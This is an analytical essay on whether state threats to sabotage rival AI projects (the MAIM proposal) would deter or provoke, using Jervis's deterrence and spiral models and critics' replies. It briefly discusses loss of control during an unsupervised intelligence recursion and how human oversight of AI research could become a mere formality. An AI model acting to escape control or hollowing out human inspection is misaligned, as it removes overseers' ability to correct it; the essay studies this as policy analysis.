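# Threats to sabotage rival AI projects: deterrence or the start of a spiral?

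## Jervis's two models and the threat to sabotage an AI project

A sabotage threat is a state's declared readiness to disrupt a rival's AI project, by covert, cyber or military means, if the project passes a certain point. Some strategists propose that governments make such threats to stop any one state from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and using it to dominate the others. Whether the policy would work depends a good deal on how the threatened state interprets it.

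Suppose state A announces that it will disable state B's largest AI project, the datacentres where B trains its most capable systems, if the project passes a certain point. B's leaders might decide that A only wants to prevent a bid for dominance and will leave the datacentres alone if B stops short of that point. Then B has a reason to hold back. But they might instead decide that A wants B weak, has already prepared the attack, and will find a pretext whether or not B stops. In that case holding back would leave B behind and no safer, and speeding up, hiding the work or striking first would all start to look sensible.

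Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described both reactions in the third chapter of his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The chapter contains two accounts of how conflicts begin, which scholars now call the deterrence model and the spiral model.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

According to Domsalla's summary of Jervis, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, the great danger in the deterrence model is that an aggressor comes to believe that the states defending the existing order are weak in capability or will. Concessions strengthen that belief, because the aggressor assumes that its threats produced them and that more threats will produce more. It therefore raises its demands. When the defender changes course and warns that it will fight, the aggressor takes the warning for a bluff and pushes far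 enough to cause a conflict. The remedy is for the defender to be firm early and consistently.

In the spiral model, conflict arises when states that want safety frighten each other. One state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. Alarmed or angered, the other state arms itself, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

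MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a course on American foreign policy, compares the mistakes behind each model. The spiral model involves one mistake, which is that a state punishes another in the false belief that punishment will help. The deterrence model involves two, because one state makes concessions in the false belief that they will help, and the other then wrongly assumes that the first state's later threats are empty. The models lead to opposite policies because threats calm the target in the deterrence model and inflame it in the spiral model, while concessions do the reverse. A government that picks the wrong model therefore pushes the target towards the behaviour the government feared.

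The main historical example for the deterrence model is the Second World War and the 1930s, when Britain treated Hitler's Germany as a country with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judged that this policy was well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, and that it helped destroy Europe because Germany was not. The main example for the spiral model is 1914, when governments that expected attack mobilised against each other within days. Study notes on a later essay by Jervis, kept at adambrown.info, explicitly link the two models to the two world wars. The British gave Hitler the benefit of the doubt partly because they had come to think of the First World War as an avoidable mistake, so the lesson they drew from that war helped produce the error that the deterrence model warns of.

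In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and takes the common meaning to be any conflict that reinforces itself. He separates three types by cause. In the type that grows out of the security dilemma, a state takes its protective measures deliberately, aware of their likely effects. In the AI case, State A might know that its announcement will frighten B and make it anyway because it can think of no safer course. Making A aware of B's fear therefore might not prevent the spiral.

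### Why a hostile reply settles nothing

Suppose A makes its announcement, and six months later B has moved chips underground, tightened its secrecy and put more money into training. An official in A who holds the deterrence model will say that B was always bent on dominance and that the threat was too vague or too weak to deter it. A colleague who holds the spiral model will say that B wanted to be safe and responded this way because the threat convinced it that it was in danger. Both explanations fit all of these facts, but the first official will recommend a sharper threat, while the colleague will recommend withdrawing the one already made.

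A peaceful reply is not much more informative. If B stops short of the point, it may never have intended to go further, though A will be tempted to attribute this to the threat.

Jervis concluded that disputes of this kind are largely about the adversary's intentions. People who disagreed over how firm to be with the Soviet Union mostly disagreed over what it wanted, and they could not settle that with general theories about threats. Jervis usually wrote of aggressors and status-quo powers. Later formal theorists call them greedy states, which want to gain at others' expense even when they are safe, and security-seeking states, which would leave others alone if they were sure of their own safety. Firmness is the right response to a greedy state but can backfire badly with a security-seeking one.

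MIT OpenCourseWare adds a complication. What the target wants is one matter, and what the target believes about itself is another. Threats are safest against an aggressor who knows that it is one, because such a state is only probing to see whether others have found it out. Some aggressors sincerely think of themselves as injured parties, and for them conciliation may be the safer course even though their aims are aggressive. The handout lists three further considerations, and with an AI project they do not all point the same way:

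- *Legitimacy.* Conceding to an illegitimate claim invites more claims. But a state that believes its claim is legitimate will take firmness badly, and a government that builds datacentres on its own soil will very probably believe it is within its rights.
- *Strength.* A strong state is more likely to read a concession as surrender to its threats. Since the states that could attempt superintelligence are the strongest there are, this counts in favour of firmness.
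- *Whether gains accumulate.* Some concessions hand over assets that let the other side demand more later. A lead in AI looks like an asset of this kind, especially if AI systems speed up the making of their successors, and this too favours firmness.

So there would be reason to worry about letting B get ahead even if it were known to seek only security, and about how B would react to a threat even if it were known to be greedy.

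### The proposal

The best-known proposal for a sabotage threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals respond with "preventive sabotage", escalating from espionage to missiles. The three most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human in the loop. They argue that rivals would act because such a project would endanger everyone if its makers lost control of the AI, and would leave everyone else at the makers' mercy if they kept it. They believe the leading AI powers are already in roughly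 this position, but still want the threat made openly because deterrence requires each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge.

Deterrence is persuading another state not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Assurance is the promise, stated or implied in a threat, that the target will not be harmed if it complies. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes it is about to be attacked. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", as Jervis recalls, though he also said that no government which thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment.

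By these definitions, A is threatening a preventive attack in order to deter, which is an unusual combination. In the 1930s, the firm policy would have been to tell Germany that an invasion would mean war, and Germany could have stayed safe by not invading anyone. Under MAIM, A would attack B for gaining capability inside B's own borders, and B may want that capability for medicine, commerce or its own defence as well as for domination.

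Assurance therefore carries more weight here than it may seem to. Deterrence depends on the costs that the target perceives and on how probable it thinks they are, as Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception*, and it can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about either. Two probabilities matter to B. One, call it *p*, is B's estimate of the chance that A will sabotage the project if it goes past the point. The other, *q*, is B's estimate of the chance that A will sabotage it even if B stops. If G is what B gains from going past the point undisturbed and L is what it loses to sabotage, going on is worth (1 − *p*)G − *p*L and stopping is worth −*q*L. B does better to stop only when

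(*p* − *q*)L > (1 − *p*)G.

With invented values of 20 for G, 10 for L and 0.9 for *p*, B takes the threat very seriously. If *q* is 0.1, B expects to lose 1 by stopping and 7 by going on, so it stops. If *q* is 0.8, B expects to lose 8 by stopping and still 7 by going on, so it goes on. The threat is equally credible in both cases, but B's belief about what happens to a state that complies has changed. The calculation is crude, since it ignores B's options of hiding the project, hardening it or striking first, and assumes that sabotage does equal harm whenever it comes. But it shows how the two models differ. In the deterrence model a threat fails because *p* is too low, while in the spiral model it can fail because *q* is too high, and an announcement that raises *p* may well raise *q* too.

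### The security dilemma and its two conditions

The idea that fear alone can make a state that wants only safety believe the worst of another is older than Jervis. John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named the problem in his 1950 article "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He argued that groups with no common authority over them must protect themselves, and that the power they gather to do so makes others less secure, so the others gather power too. The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion a year later in *History and Human Relations*. He stressed that a government knows it means no harm, but finds it hard to remember that its neighbour has no way of seeing this.

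Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. He used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to show how it can trap states that want the same thing. If the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag and all eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first. Voicing his suspicion makes the problem worse because it gives the others reason to suspect him.

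If A and B would both most like a world in which nobody rushes to superintelligence, they are in a stag hunt, and B mainly needs reassurance from A. They may instead be in a game of Chicken, where each side would like to exploit the other but regards a total breakdown as the worst result, so the side that convincingly refuses to give way wins. Chicken is the game in which a sabotage threat ought to work. But Jervis warned that unless a state can make breakdown the worst outcome for its opponent, coercion is likely to fail in the short run, because the opponent can refuse, and to be dangerous in the long run, because the opponent is likely to conclude that the state is aggressive. For a sabotage threat to work, then, B has to fear the collapse of relations with A more than it fears coming second in AI. That condition is hard to meet if B agrees with *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper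 that proposed MAIM, that coming second could put a state's survival at risk.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends above all on whether offence has the advantage over defence and whether offensive measures look different from defensive ones. Together, these two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
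| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even states that want only safety behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible ways to be safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get warning of it. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world at top right. None fully matched the one at top left, though Europe before 1914 had a good deal in common with it. Bismarck's quick and easy victories had taught governments that attacking worked, and each army believed that it could disrupt the other's mobilisation by moving first. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong, but they had acted on what they believed. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, so the same hostile governments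 prepared their navies for defence even as their armies rushed to attack.

Jervis split the question of whether offence or defence has the advantage into two parts, a distinction that is useful for AI. One part is whether it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is much cheaper than defending against it. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one, they estimate, would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. They want deterrence by sabotage to be feasible, so their estimates deserve some caution, but if the estimates are right, offence has the advantage.

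It is less clear whether striking first is better than waiting. Jervis pointed out that vulnerability is dangerous only in certain places. A bomber that an enemy can destroy on its runway has to take off early or not at all. But B does not need its datacentre to attack A's, so if A sabotages B's project, B can still hit back with hackers and missiles. "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on something like this when it compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence, which Jervis treated as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, since the attacker can expect to be destroyed in turn. The comparison holds only while retaliation would hurt the saboteur more than the sabotage helped it, and a state that is far behind in AI has little of its own to lose to sabotage. The comparison also weakens as B's project nears success, because once the AI is itself a weapon, or is about to design one, B must use it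 before A destroys it.

The condition that offence and defence look alike seems to hold for AI projects almost by nature. The same chips can run a customer service assistant, train a model for drug discovery or carry out an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem, and propose inspections so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from an ordinary one. A's preparations are just as ambiguous. If B finds A's intruders in its network, it cannot tell from the break-in whether they are there to watch for a dangerous project, to be ready to stop one, or to cripple a competitor. At the interwar disarmament talks, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis thought this too pessimistic for fortresses and heavy guns, which practical people could tell apart,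 but it would be bolder to claim that they could tell an offensive computer cluster from a defensive one.

On present evidence, AI projects are closer to the most dangerous case in Jervis's table than to the safest. Better protection or effective inspections could move them toward the safest.

### Whether any government has made the threat

A short search of news reports up to the end of November 2026 found no government that had publicly threatened to sabotage another state's AI project for advancing too far, but it may have missed one. Governments can also make such threats in private, or prepare for sabotage without announcing it.

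The closest case found is a threat from Iran. On 30 November, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the country's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened to attack American-linked datacentres in the Middle East if the White House ordered fresh strikes on Iran. He spoke of causing the "greatest economic crisis of the century". The targets are AI infrastructure, but this is traditional deterrence, because the threat is tied to an American attack rather than to an advance in AI.

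One host of such datacentres had by then reacted to being a target. The United Arab Emirates is replacing a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. This is evidence that a threat can lead to hardening, but it is weak evidence of how a target would respond if it could make itself safer by slowing its AI work. Iran's dispute is with Washington over military strikes, and the Emirates could not have escaped it by slowing theirs.

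In the United States, the idea of sabotaging rival AI projects has reached think tanks. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former Obama administration official. The passages quoted in TechRadar's article on the report are more guarded than its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which presents the report as a call for air strikes. Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that this might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. These are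 a former official's options rather than a government's declared policy, so the question of how a target would read a sabotage threat still concerns a proposal.

Advocates of MAIM expect the threat to deter the target. Others expect the target to see it as notice of an attack and act on that. A third position is that neither outcome can be assumed in general, because how the target interprets the threat depends on what each side wants and what each believes about the other.

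## The case that the target would be deterred

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger from a rival's superintelligence would drive states to sabotage its development, that sabotage would be fairly easy because large AI projects are fragile, and that a state which understood this would not try to build superintelligence. Six months after the paper appeared, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which contains the fullest defence of the proposal.

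### Why rivals would act

The military part of the argument is that superintelligence could let its owner invent weapons faster than anyone else. The owner might develop a way to subdue rivals while their nuclear forces stay intact, such as a cyberattack that wrecks a country's infrastructure. Worse, it might defeat those nuclear forces by using AI to find submarines and mobile launchers or to design a missile shield that works. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly because everyone else's fate would then depend on the owner's goodwill, which rivals would be unwise to count on. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

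If a state loses control of its AI, the harm will spread beyond its borders. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the likely outcome of a full-speed intelligence recursion with today's safeguards, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a recursion to alarm even the state's allies.

The argument therefore works whatever a rival believes about how hard AI is to control. To be unworried, a government would have to believe both that the AI's owner will keep control of it and that no destabilising military breakthroughs are left to find. In a podcast interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks doubted that many would believe the second.

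Frightened rivals will not necessarily act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, so these precedents are better evidence that governments are tempted to attack than that they actually do.

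Some critics, including the AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that governments will see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little prompting, because spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but political leaders would have to be convinced before ordering an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. He expected more officials to come to share this view as AI's importance became obvious.

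### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing
2. covert sabotage, which slows or degrades the project without announcing itself
3. overt cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

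"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It proposes spelling out the escalation ladder so that each side can recognise how far the other has gone and does not mistake a limited act for the opening of a war. It also recommends building large datacentres far from cities, where an attack would endanger fewer people.

Besides the exposure of datacentres to missiles, Hendrycks and Khoja cite lax security at most AI companies and a chip supply chain so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but doing so would take time and effort it would otherwise put into staying competitive.

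Researchers with quite different policy aims broadly share this view of the present. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they judge that AI projects are probably easy to detect and sabotage as long as training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, which would make the regime unstable. Security also has to fall within a rather narrow range, strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another.

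### Why a state would not make the bid

MAIM works mainly by denying the target the advantage it seeks, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attacker afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the target knowing who sabotaged it, and that the comparison with mutual assured destruction was only a teaching aid. This answers several objections that judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. But it also means that MAIM does without the fear of retaliation that restrains an attacker in the nuclear case.

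Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues raise a more awkward objection. B loses its project whether it stops work or A sabotages it, so B might as well carry on and hope to keep the project.

The inequality from the previous section shows how much this matters. With a gain from success (G) of 20, a loss from sabotage (L) of 10, and a 0.1 chance that A attacks even if B stops (*q*), B does better to stop once the chance of sabotage (*p*) exceeds 0.7. Suppose instead that sabotage would leave B little worse off than stopping would, so that L is only 1. Then *p* has to exceed about 0.96. So if B stands to lose only the project, the threat won't deter B unless sabotage is nearly certain.

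Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the target would be deterred because its project has to survive every rival that considers it intolerable, and any one of them can disable it. If B faces three rivals that decide independently, and each is 70 per cent likely to act and succeed, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies if B complies. If each rival is 10 per cent likely to attack a project that has stopped at the line, the chance that at least one attacks is 27 per cent. More rivals make the threat more credible, but they also make it harder for B to believe that stopping will keep it safe.

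Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. If a state were determined to press on, threats tied to the riskiest methods would give it a reason to choose safer ones, and protecting the project would use up resources that could have gone into research. The state would learn from rising sabotage how alarmed its rivals were. If it still hardened the project and refused to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to persist in practice against such a response.

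The proposal offers a state that holds back something better than permanent abstinence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will lead to inspections and eventually to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with an agreed division of the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that in the meantime states could compete in robotics, chips and drones. Since the threats are mutual, B would also have some assurance that A could not race ahead while B waited. That assurance is probably the proposal's best feature for a state that fears losing more than it wants to win.

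### The red line at intelligence recursion

MAIM requires some activity that will trigger sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion. Research in which AI only assists people does not count. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

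The choice of line answers an objection from Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that this could happen within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line.

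The leading American developers say they have not reached a recursion but are moving towards one quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

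Anthropic produced these figures using Claude agents, which picked out about 15,000 activities from the company's messages and documents and rated AI's part in each, according to Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits that using AI to assess AI is risky and that no standard method exists.

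OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. People still set priorities and judged results, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

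A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that in October the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. They did best at routine work such as monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 per cent of the time. They still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In a recursion, AI would have to do both without people.

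Outside evidence is scarcer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI in research. But Anthropic's staff still used the models mainly as assistants, and the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public report, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's estimate for themselves.

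Forecast dates have moved closer too. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who has an interest in the company's prospects, gave a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By October he thought 2027 more likely, Vlădescu reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious, describing fully autonomous self-improvement as possible but not inevitable.

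A rival government could reasonably conclude from this that nobody has crossed the line and that somebody may do so soon. It would find it much harder to tell when that happens. Work moves up Anthropic's scale task by task, so there may be no single day on which humans stop being involved. A company could also keep a person nominally in charge who approves whatever the AI proposes. Hendrycks and colleagues write that safeguards could keep pace only with meaningful human inspection, which would slow a recursion greatly. A racing state therefore has a motive to drop that inspection, and an outsider would struggle to tell meaningful inspection from a formality.

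Both companies are also American, so going by the published figures, the first state to approach the red line could well be the United States, the home of the people who drew it.

### The replies to critics

Rehman and his colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state bidding for total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening to stop it is trying to preserve a balance of power. They even say that such a bid could count as an act of war.

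This is a strong reply if B really is making that bid, since states may usually object before a rival becomes invincible. But B's leaders may sincerely deny that they are making it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and expect norms to change as people grasp its implications. Until then, a threatened state will probably feel wronged.

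Hendrycks and Khoja have a more persuasive reply to critics who warn that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead a state to attack too early. They agree that these risks exist, but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create them whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise deny that they advocate attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may arise anyway and suggesting ways to make it more stable.

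If A would spy on B's project and prepare to disable it anyway, the proposal should be compared with a silent threat rather than with no threat. If A announced its threat, B would at least know which activities would bring an attack, which could reduce its fear that A will attack whatever B does. This works only if A means what it says about the activities it will tolerate and B believes it. The argument is also much weaker if A would not otherwise have prepared an attack, because the policy then creates a new danger for B.

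Hendrycks and Khoja also defend leaving the red line somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" constrain them without defining the word. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but argue that states could begin with a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks failed, rivals could use the early rungs of the ladder to signal that a state had gone too far.

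The comparison with cyberattacks is limited. A government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, and it can refrain without giving up anything it needs at home. But B does AI research every day, and each further step towards automation has commercial value. Vagueness about the line may make B keep well back from it, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend. It may also weaken assurance by leaving B unsure that any amount of restraint is enough.

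### What the case requires of the target

Under MAIM, firmness will work as it does in Jervis's deterrence model only if the target is bidding for dominance, can stop, and believes that stopping will end the danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues portray states as seeking security more than dominance for its own sake. They write that states compete strategically because they need to safeguard their national interests in a world without a central authority, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse. A state with these motives can still make a dangerous bid for dominance, and the prospect of sabotage can restrain it, but the threat also has to relieve the fear that made it race.

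Whether the target can stop depends on its government. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that competitive pressure largely determines what AI companies do and that he did not expect them to halt voluntarily. A state that wanted to comply would therefore have to restrain its own companies, with large sums at stake. It would also have to know when they were approaching the line, which is difficult even from inside.

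The case that B would believe stopping ends the danger depends on mutual vulnerability, inspections and the prospect of shared benefits. These are sensible things to offer, but most of them do not exist yet, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure of deterrence to bring them about. B would have to believe it was safe before most of them were in place, when it had the least reason to. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a regime as high, although they think it would slow AI development and need little cooperation to start.

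Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Strictly, this is prevention rather than preemption. The comparison supports their case in one important way. It shows that a state will attack another's programme over what the programme might become, so B would be foolish to dismiss such a threat as a bluff.

But the United States had to act because the threat alone had not stopped Iran, so the example is better evidence for sabotage than for deterrence. It also involves a superpower attacking a much weaker country without nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM is supposed to hold between states that can do each other enormous harm. And the word "ongoing" would worry a target deciding whether to comply, because it would want to know what Iran could have done to end the attacks.

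## The case that the target would expect an attack

Nuclear retaliation comes only after an attack, but a state that threatens to sabotage an AI project has to act before the project has harmed anyone, because afterwards may be too late. The state must therefore judge for itself what the project will become. Critics of MAIM argue that this makes the policy a threat of preventive war, and that a target could easily conclude an attack is coming whatever it does.

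### Attacking before the harm

Michael Mazarr, a colleague of Rehman's at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction. On his account, the Cold War stayed cold because each side had forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. He admits that both governments toyed with first-strike weapons, but says their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. Under MAIM, states would keep a first strike ready and use it when a rival's research went too far.

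The difference affects what B must do to stay safe. Under nuclear deterrence, B's leaders know whether they have launched missiles, and they know that A will know too. Under a sabotage threat, their safety depends on what A's intelligence agencies conclude about research that B considers lawful and that A cannot observe well. A might attack because an analyst misread a delivery of chips, or because a new government was more suspicious of B's intentions. Part of *q*, the chance in the earlier inequality that A attacks even if B stops, therefore comes from mistakes by A that B can do little to prevent.

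Sabotage also requires different preparations from nuclear deterrence. Missile submarines can patrol for decades without touching the country they deter, but a state that wants to be able to sabotage a project at short notice may need to steal passwords, recruit insiders and plant malicious code beforehand, much of it inside the project itself. If B discovers these preparations, it has found the first stage of an attack, even if A has said it would carry out the rest only under certain conditions.

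Mazarr had made a similar case in March 2025, in a commentary with Rehman and Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist. They expected each side to watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the moment of danger had arrived. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought B would have a reason to hurry, because it could probably block A's strike if it reached superintelligence first. A can reason the same way, which gives it a motive to strike early.

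The commentary also argues that the threat isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about a hair trigger, because a target that doesn't believe a threat has little reason to panic about it. But B could doubt that A can destroy its AI industry and still expect a smaller attack. A state that is losing the race might even accept retaliation against its own AI sector. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen in his chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

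Chinese state media have already treated one American discussion of sabotage, the CNAS report, as close to a plan. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, focused on military strikes, which Stokes had put last. It noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that such ideas could enter official policy. It concluded that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had slipped into "fantasies of force".

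Global Times has an interest in stirring up anger at the United States, so its commentary is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. But the headline in TechRadar, which has no such interest, was just as alarming. An official declaration would give Chinese readers much better grounds for expecting an attack than a former official's report.

### What A would be able to see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. One is a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. They call this the "salami slicing problem" and worry that A would never find the right moment to act. B has the opposite worry, because it cannot tell whether A, having tolerated ten steps, will tolerate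 the eleventh.

Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so B might also blame A for a third state's sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that MAIM can deter without attribution. But A's promise not to attack a compliant B reassures B less if B cannot tell whether A has kept it.

Wildeford and Delaney mostly doubt that states would carry out sabotage. They argue that governments regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous, and that even a cyberattack could provoke an American nuclear response. Their article therefore only partly supports the view that B should expect an attack.

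Wildeford and Delaney's analysis is more useful for understanding how a threatened country might reason, because they assume that the United States is ahead and China is making the threats. They seriously consider having the United States promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and deliberately make its progress hard for China to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination over red lines. They also expect that American politicians could portray negotiating under such a threat as giving in to blackmail. They find defiance a plausible response even though they understand the case for MAIM well and think parts of it are valuable.

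*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern that state's capability and will, the size of the threat, and whether the target responds to incentives. None requires the target to believe that stopping will keep it safe.

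In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that AI progress is hard to monitor. Chips and datacentres are relatively easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data, which outsiders rarely see. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less than leading American models cost. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, that intelligence agencies would have to watch. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for the agencies to follow.

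He distinguishes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when China was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design that really did put China on the verge of superintelligence. A government that considers the second mistake fatal will accept many of the first kind to avoid it.

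An invented example shows what this could mean for B. Suppose A's agencies examine 200 suspicious episodes, of which ten are real intelligence recursions. They recognise nine of the ten, but also raise the alarm over 19 of the 190 innocent episodes, or one in ten. About two in three of A's 28 alarms are then false. Even quite good intelligence could give A more reasons to attack innocent projects than guilty ones, because the innocent ones are so much more common.

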